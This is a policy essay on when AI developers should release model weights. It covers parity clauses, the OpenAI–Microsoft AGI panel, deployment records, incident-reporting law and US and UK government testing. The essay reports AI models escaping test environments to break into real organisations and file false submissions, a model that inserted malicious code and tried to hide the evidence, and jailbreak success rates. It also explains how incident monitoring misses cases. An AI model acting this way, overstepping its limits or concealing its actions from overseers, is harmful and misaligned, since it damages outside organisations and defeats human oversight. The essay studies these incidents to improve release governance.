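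Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

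Both clauses resemble a parity condition, and under both, the developer itself confirms that the condition is met. OpenAI promised to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards were still stronger, but gave no outsider the power to reject that claim. Neither company has to consult the rival, though the rival may dispute the conclusion.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 shows what such a finding might look like. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that attackers now had access to models as capable as Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic did not use these results to loosen its own rules, but a developer would need to establish these facts under either clause.

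Anthropic was well placed to make the comparison, since it had full access to its own model and could download Z.ai's. But it competes with Z.ai, and a report that a free rival is dangerous could help it commercially. Two outside results give its account some support. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for cyber. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months before, which is roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A framework could require an outside result like these before the developer relaxes anything.

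Zhang notes that any claim about added risk depends on agreement about what people could do without the new model, which is often hard to establish. Outside confirmation would not remove this difficulty, because two honest certifiers could agree on every score and still disagree about whether attackers were using the rival's model.

### The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let outsiders verify a claim about capability that had a lot of money riding on it. Their earlier contract gave Microsoft extensive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the agreement they announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would have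 to verify any such decision.

Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, so the panel could expect each company to point out weaknesses in the other's evidence. A parity condition usually has no such opponent, because the developer wants to publish and nobody with access to the withheld model has a reason to argue against publication.

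The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members, or what evidence they would see. The panel also had no stated role in opening weights. The announcement separately allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria", but the companies did not publish the criteria or say who would apply them. It is unclear whether the criteria set a maximum, to stop OpenAI from giving away technology that Microsoft was paying for, or served some other purpose. Microsoft could presumably object to a release that broke the criteria, an option Musk's followers did not have with Grok 3. But Microsoft's interest would be commercial, and it might not object to a dangerous model that met the criteria.

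In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April they amended the contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so a verdict from the panel would no longer end them. The companies could remove the panel's main function this way because they had created the panel by private agreement. The April announcement did not mention the panel or the criteria for open weights, and outsiders cannot tell whether either is still in the contract.

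## What a clean deployment record can show

A clean-record condition requires a period of use without serious incidents, because test scores can't show what people will do with a model once they have it. OpenAI tried a similar approach in 2019.

### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones for spam and fake news. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

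In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. It did not specify how much misuse would do so. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the weights.

That statement rested on a narrow search. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, staff monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. OpenAI had no usage logs because people ran the smaller versions on their own machines. Skilled groups working for a state would be unlikely to plan in a public forum, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

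OpenAI partnered with four universities and institutes to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible the model's text was, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Other partners studied the model's biases and how to detect its text. The partners could confirm what GPT-2 was capable of, but not that nobody was misusing it. Anyone could search the same forums again, but finding nothing a second time would add little evidence.

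One advantage of the GPT-2 record over that of a modern hosted service was that it came from people who had the weights and could alter them, although their model was smaller than the one OpenAI was about to publish. A hosted service gives the developer detailed logs, but its users cannot alter the model.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

Detailed logs are useful only if someone searches them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then began searching its test records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents.

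In all these cases the developer was testing whether a model could break into a fictional target. The security company Irregular had built or was running the tests. They were supposed to have no internet connection but did, and the models reached real organisations.

| Developer and incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
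| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta, one intrusion | No date given | Probably by late July | 5 August |
| Google, three intrusions | May | Irregular told developers in late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, false visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October |

Anthropic had the transcripts of the January intrusion for about seven months before it noticed them. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, but its search missed a set of transcripts that it found in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. When Anthropic contacted the first three affected organisations, the two it could reach had not detected anything.

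Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company reported no further cases of similar or greater severity. Within weeks it had found more incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, and that another false submission, a tip about a homicide, had reached the Philadelphia police. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic may have considered these incidents less severe, or its search may have been poorly suited to finding them. Either way, the record was still incomplete after the search.

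Google's delay came after the incidents had been discovered. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July, but that Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Anyone who checked Google's public record at the start of September would have found no such incident.

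An evaluator can rely on a record that later changes, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model in February. In March METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the model's sabotage risk and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The fourth intrusion had already happened by then, during a test of an early version of the same model. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, and METR had suspected that some misbehaviour remained undetected, but it judged the model without knowing about the most serious example.

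Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and confirmed the break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter asking for a time-stamped account of the break-in, its detection and Meta's response. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the break-in came before the launch.

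Whether any of this mattered would depend on how the release condition was worded. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta occurred in evaluations, not in customer use. A developer that promised to open a model after "a year of hosted service without a serious incident" could therefore still meet its condition despite all of them. If the promise counted every serious incident involving the model, the condition would not be met, although the developer would still have to say whether an early version counts as the same model.

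### How much zero incidents can prove

Even a complete record leaves some uncertainty about the rate of serious incidents. In the simplest case, sessions are independent and each has the same small probability, p, of a serious incident. The chance of seeing no incidents in n sessions is then (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This equals 5 per cent when pn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

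After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 33,000 sessions. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty.

This bound assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, at 0.03 per cent. A developer with no known incidents in 100,000 sessions therefore could not rule out as many as 30,000 incidents across a service of 100 million sessions.

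Finding one incident raises the upper bound on the incident rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If monitoring catches only one incident in ten, the bound rises to 30/n even when no incidents are found. A certifier would therefore do better to measure how well the developer detects incidents than to argue over whether one borderline case should count.

Sessions are also rarely independent. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500, led to intrusions. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company. Repeating an exercise produces less new information than trying a different one. If 1,000 customers each use a model for the same routine job 100 times, the 100,000 sessions may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones, which would put the bound at 0.3 per cent.

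A clean deployment record is weakest as evidence about the rare users who have both the skill and the intention to cause a disaster. If one user in a million is such a person, a service with 100,000 users would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of what that person could do with the model.

Dangerous situations can be just as rare. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the intrusions, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in one exercise, and newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary customers might go years without creating those conditions, and the model's record would stay clean until someone did.

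### What changes when users have the weights

A hosted model's deployment record reflects both the model and its safeguards. In its July report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta could not rule out that the model was high-risk in cybersecurity without safeguards, and it kept the high rating for chemistry and biology. As with the original Muse Spark, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower because of the hosted service's safeguards. A clean year on that service would be evidence that those safeguards worked, but most of them would be lost if the weights were published.

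Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse in a year. Filters stop 980, and staff notice 19 of the other 20 in time to close the accounts. The public record shows one incident. If the developer then publishes the weights, all 1,000 attempts can go ahead without filters or account bans. Some will fail because the attackers lack skill or materials, but other people may try for the first time because nobody is logging what they do.

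The 2026 intrusions partly show how models behave without those protections, because the developers had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that a separate filter on dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. With the filters on, the record would have looked better even though the models were the same.

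Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a reasonable argument for a hosted service, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can give it that instruction or retrain it to comply. The Middlebury team's work on GPT-2 showed this in 2019, when OpenAI's forum searches were finding no direct misuse.

A hosted record can still help a certifier by revealing faults that appear without an attacker, such as bad medical advice or GPT-4o's excessive flattery. Those faults would probably persist in the published weights. Logs of blocked requests also help because they show what people tried to do and how often. For an open release, the 980 blocked attempts in the example are more informative than the single successful one.

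A certifier can also learn more from a bad record than from a good one. If people have caused serious harm with a model despite filters and bans, opening the weights will probably make matters worse. If no one has caused such harm, the certifier still needs a worst-case fine-tuning test to find out what the safeguards were preventing.

### What developers have to report by law

Three laws require official incident reports, which a certifier might use instead of the developer's own account, but all three set a high threshold for reporting.

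| Law | Incidents covered | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | Anonymous combined figures each year, from January 2027 |
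| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |

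A voluntary code makes the European deadline more precise. A developer that signs it has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harms. Meta has refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to Meta.

California's AI safety law had its first prominent test when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and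 happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore truthfully report no critical safety incidents in a year when its models broke into several companies.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to tighten SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement specified no penalties.

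The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If nobody had opened Anthropic's January transcripts, the 15 days would never have begun, even if the intrusion had met the threshold. The EU Act is somewhat stricter because developers must track serious incidents as well as report them.

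### The figures that stay private

California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law. The state's annual report will combine and anonymise them and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It might show that four incidents occurred across the industry, but not which models caused them. A certifier deciding whether to approve one model's release would need the original reports.

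The certifier would also need figures that incident reports don't have to contain. To calculate the bound of 3/n, it needs n, the number of sessions the developer monitored. It would also want the number of users, the share of sessions checked by software, how many alerts a person read, and how many accounts the developer closed. Anthropic published the number of transcripts it had searched. In Sabin's account, Google confirmed three incidents but gave no such figure.

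Near misses are even harder to find. A model might attempt an intrusion and fail, or a filter might stop a dangerous request that the model would have answered. Neither would normally meet a legal threshold. Companies tell METR about some incidents privately, and METR (2026) analyzes these alongside publicly reported cases. METR therefore knows about more incidents than the public does, but it still depends on what each company chooses to share.

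The details of each event matter too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that existing reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. The Mythos 5 case shows why a certifier might need that material. In July Anthropic wrote that the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. An outsider who had only the July summary would have accepted its more reassuring explanation.

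### Rewarding a developer that does not look

Requiring a clean record before a developer can publish a model's weights gives the developer a reason to search its logs less carefully. Suppose a model causes an average of five serious incidents a year. If the developer detects 90 per cent of them, it has about a 1 per cent chance of recording none in a year. If it detects 10 per cent, the chance rises to 61 per cent. The developer can therefore improve its record by employing fewer investigators, without making the model safer.

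A developer that regrets its promise has the opposite incentive, and could count trivial faults as serious incidents so that it never has to open the weights. Both problems shrink if the promise defines a serious incident in advance and someone other than the developer applies the definition.

The 2026 cases show that simply counting incidents can be unfair. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published a growing list of incidents. A competitor that searched nothing would have had a cleaner record. A better condition would set a minimum standard for the search and treat an inadequate search as a failure, however few incidents it found.

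A certifier could test how well monitoring detects serious incidents by planting examples. It might insert 50 realistic transcripts into the logs without telling the monitoring team which ones they were. If the team found 45, the certifier could estimate that monitoring catches about 90 per cent of similar incidents. If it found 5, the absence of other reports would not be reassuring. The planted transcripts would have to vary, since a team may be good at finding network intrusions and still miss false visa applications.

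Reading a random sample of logs is a weak way to find rare incidents. If an outsider read 3,000 sessions out of 100 million and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or 100,000 incidents. The outsider should instead run its own search across all the logs, read the most suspicious results, and check a smaller random sample for types of incident that the search may have missed. To protect users' privacy, it could do this on the developer's computers and take away only counts and redacted examples.

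Anthropic's agreement with METR is a step in this direction. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was initially due to last eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, so the arrangement helped before METR had reached any findings. But Anthropic agreed to the investigation after finding the first incidents, and a certifier would need similar access throughout the period the record covers.

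The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, and that it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. An investigator that depends on the company for future access may still hesitate to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors would not fear losing it after publishing unflattering results. The same board could choose who inspects the logs.

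The certifier should also wait before closing the record. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion. If that delay were typical, a twelve-month record examined on its last day would be reasonably complete only for the first five months. A developer could shorten the wait by searching more often. It should also search again just before release, using what it has learned from incidents elsewhere.

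Employees may know about a problem that none of these checks would find, such as an instruction to stop searching until after a release. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations of the law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed that protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the logs or a contractor at a testing company might not qualify.

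Whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, and the state decides whether to pass them to other agencies. An employee could warn the state that a developer had hidden an incident, and the certifier might still approve the release without hearing of the warning. A developer that makes a clean-record promise could address this by giving staff and contractors written permission to contact the certifier directly, with the same protection from dismissal and lawsuits they would have when reporting to the state.

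## Government testing in the United States and Britain

Government testers don't rely on developers for funding, and some can draw on classified knowledge of how attackers work. But the two best known, CAISI and UK AISI, test unreleased models only when the developer agrees, and neither can stop a release.

### The two institutes

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations and had agreements with five leading developers. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary review that OpenAI,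 Google and others had joined.

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have also voluntarily let it test their models before release. It has published results for models that the public could not use, including a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that the model completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

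The following month, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. CAISI would reportedly continue testing and share its results inside the government. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd raised the reported pause with two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Gizmodo named among those who had given the instruction.

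The pause can't have covered everything, because CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. If the pause applied mainly to American models, it covered the reports that someone certifying an American developer's release would have to publish.

### The American programme of 2026

In May the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, announced that several agencies would jointly test advanced models before release, but the plan soon became weaker.

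In *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the newsletter The Batch had called it a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. A draft executive order contained compulsory elements and a review of up to 90 days, but CPO Magazine reported that the White House dropped it in mid-May after technology executives lobbied against it.

President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing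 a model. It doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

Ten days later the government showed that it could act forcefully without a licensing system when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate these users from other users, so it switched the models off worldwide.

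According to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, the order came after another company found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The order was not based on a systematic evaluation. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

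On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to talks with Cairncross's office and the White House science office, and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

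CNBC reported in July that the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. That may be true of the final decision to release, but according to Altman the government was approving individual customers. A developer that had just seen Anthropic switch off two models would also have found a government request hard to refuse.

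### What was in force by December

The White House finished its review framework at the start of August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results. Officials showed company representatives the final document at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People familiar with the process told Axios that it was still unclear who would review models and which models the framework covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework on 10 September.

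Later measures added promises but no power to stop a release. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. On 9 October a White House task force called incident reporting a national security obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In early December the companies agreed to deadlines under the accord, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still called the accord nonbinding.

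| Measure | Date in 2026 | Force on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on testing | 2 June | Voluntary |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Compulsory, later lifted |
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | June | A request about one model |
| Review framework | August | Voluntary |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nonbinding |
| Incident reporting | 9 October | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |

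None of these measures requires a developer to have a model tested before publishing its weights. The only compulsory restriction on a release worked because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order.

### How Britain lost early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing, although similar American organisations had. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the decision caused concern within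 the British government and at the institute.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Cairncross's office had made the request. A British official confirmed the report, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement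 that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

The American government had a plausible security reason to test first. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get the model. But that would justify only a short delay, and the reports mention no deadline for finishing the American tests.

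On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal did not require them to do so, so UK AISI's access again depended on their consent.

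### When the certifier needs permission

Suppose a developer had promised to publish a model's weights on 1 October 2026 if UK AISI found that publication would give attackers little extra help. The American request would have kept the model from the institute even if the developer had been willing to submit it. Anyone able to keep the model from the tester could remove the check if the promise treated a missing finding as approval, or block the promised release if it treated a missing finding as refusal.

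A promise that relies on a government tester should therefore name a substitute and state how long the developer will wait for a finding. If neither tester gets access, the developer should keep the weights closed, because it can still publish them later. The tester should then announce who refused access and when. In September the public learned of the American request from a news report based on unnamed sources.

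An evaluator outside government would be a better substitute for UK AISI than CAISI, because one White House office could affect what both institutes test or report. Cairncross's office took part in asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and asked developers to keep models from Britain, and Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. The developer would need to have agreed in advance to give the outside evaluator access.

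Dependence on consent can also affect what an institute publishes, because an institute that needs a company's next model has a reason to be careful about criticising its current one. Earlier in the summer, UK AISI had reported that an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then tried to hide the evidence. The official reason for withholding later models was unrelated to that report.

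The institutes need no permission to test weights that are already public, but by then their findings can't prevent the release. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the weights were due, but they could not have made Moonshot delay the release even if they had found something alarming.

### How the institutes compare

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement, and vulnerable to American objections |
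| Competence | Tests cyber and general ability, and can work with US intelligence agencies | Strong published record on cyber |
| Independence from developers | They do not pay it, but it needs their cooperation | The same |
| Independence from politics | Weak, since the White House can halt its reports | Outside American control, but answers to the British government |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

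CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for reliable and systematic testing. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. In its worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that someone misusing the model could spend a seven-figure sum on computing. If each such test cost $2 million, CAISI's entire budget would pay for only seven. Bloomberg, quoted by Stan, describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

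Private evaluators would struggle to match the government's classified expertise. An intelligence agency may know which software flaws a hostile state has already found, and therefore whether the flaws a model finds would be new to that state. Secret test questions also keep developers from training their models on the answers. But when both the questions and the threshold are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same standard to two companies. The NSA could keep its questions secret and still publish the result, the date and a cryptographic hash of the weights it tested.

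The classified tests also cover only hacking, so a model could pass them without anyone in the programme examining what it can do in biology.

Politics is a more serious problem for the American programme than for the British one. CAISI has a mandate to advance American AI, and the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way if someone had reported a similar jailbreak in GPT-5.5. There is no proof that they singled out Anthropic, but outsiders could not rule it out because officials did not explain the June restrictions. UK AISI is outside that dispute, though Britain has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the American government and companies.

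### Whether to test open models

The August framework apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip-maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from safety review.

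MacCarthy's best example is Muse Spark. Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 after the break-in by version 1.1, and he sees no sense in exempting a model from review because its developer intends to publish the weights.

The June order contains no such exemption, since it defines covered models by their hacking ability. The exemption is especially hard to apply to a model with a release condition, which starts as a hosted service and becomes open later. The government might review the model at launch, with the developer's filters in place, but not again when the developer publishes the weights. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it covers this case.

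Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in a statement Anthropic published in July. He opposes banning open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thinks both sides should use testing to determine whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assume the answer.

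Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training another model on their answers). This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and withdraw the model. A better answer is to remove the safeguards before the test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the altered model can do.

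MacCarthy writes that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The answer shows that the refusals were gone, but a government laboratory would still have to check whether the instructions were correct.

The other main objection is that foreign developers can ignore an American rule. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them, and that making a dangerous model harder to find would deter some people, as bans on other harmful goods do. He also proposes making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

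Amodei is closer to Peng on this point. He thinks that barring American businesses from using a model wouldn't stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that testing would have to be global to be effective. Both arguments concern models that are already public. The US government has much more influence over an American developer that hasn't yet published its weights, and a foreign release doesn't weaken that influence.

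Foreign releases can limit what a test achieves, because blocking an American model may only lead more people to use an equally capable Chinese one. The government could therefore spend most of its limited testing budget on models clearly more capable than any already open, and let weaker ones through after a brief check.

Another objection is commercial. Fudan University argues that mandatory testing would suit Anthropic, which already pays for extensive safety work, and would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI, which also wanted stricter rules than the June order, and adds that such reviews could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Amodei responds that tests should apply only above a capability threshold, which would exempt most start-ups and academic projects. The threshold would not help a start-up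 trying to build an open model at the frontier. The government could pay for the tests so that a smaller company would not have to give up a release because of their cost.

### A bargain in place of a rule

American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies using the exemption should in return have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

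The proposal combines a delay condition with a safety test, and it addresses a weakness of voluntary promises. Musk faced no legal penalty when xAI missed its date for opening Grok 3's weights. Under the safe harbour, a company that missed its date could lose a legal protection it valued. Developers elsewhere could plan around the schedule, and several hosting companies could compete to offer each model cheaply. This is intended to draw users away from Chinese models, which the proposal describes as the global default for open weights.

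The bargain also exposes the evaluator to opposing pressures. A company that wants to publish would like its model to pass, but one that wants the antitrust protection without releasing its weights might want its models to keep failing. The evaluator would have to explain each failure, and the company should have to offer a safer or less capable model within a fixed time or lose the protection. Someone would also have to check that the published model was not much weaker than the one the company had been selling.

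A safe harbour applies only to companies that choose to claim it. Meta, Nvidia or a start-up such as Reflection AI could publish weights without claiming it and so avoid the evaluation. A safe harbour might therefore lead companies that now keep their models closed to release more of them openly, while leaving the most active American publishers of open weights unexamined.

### Mandatory vetting

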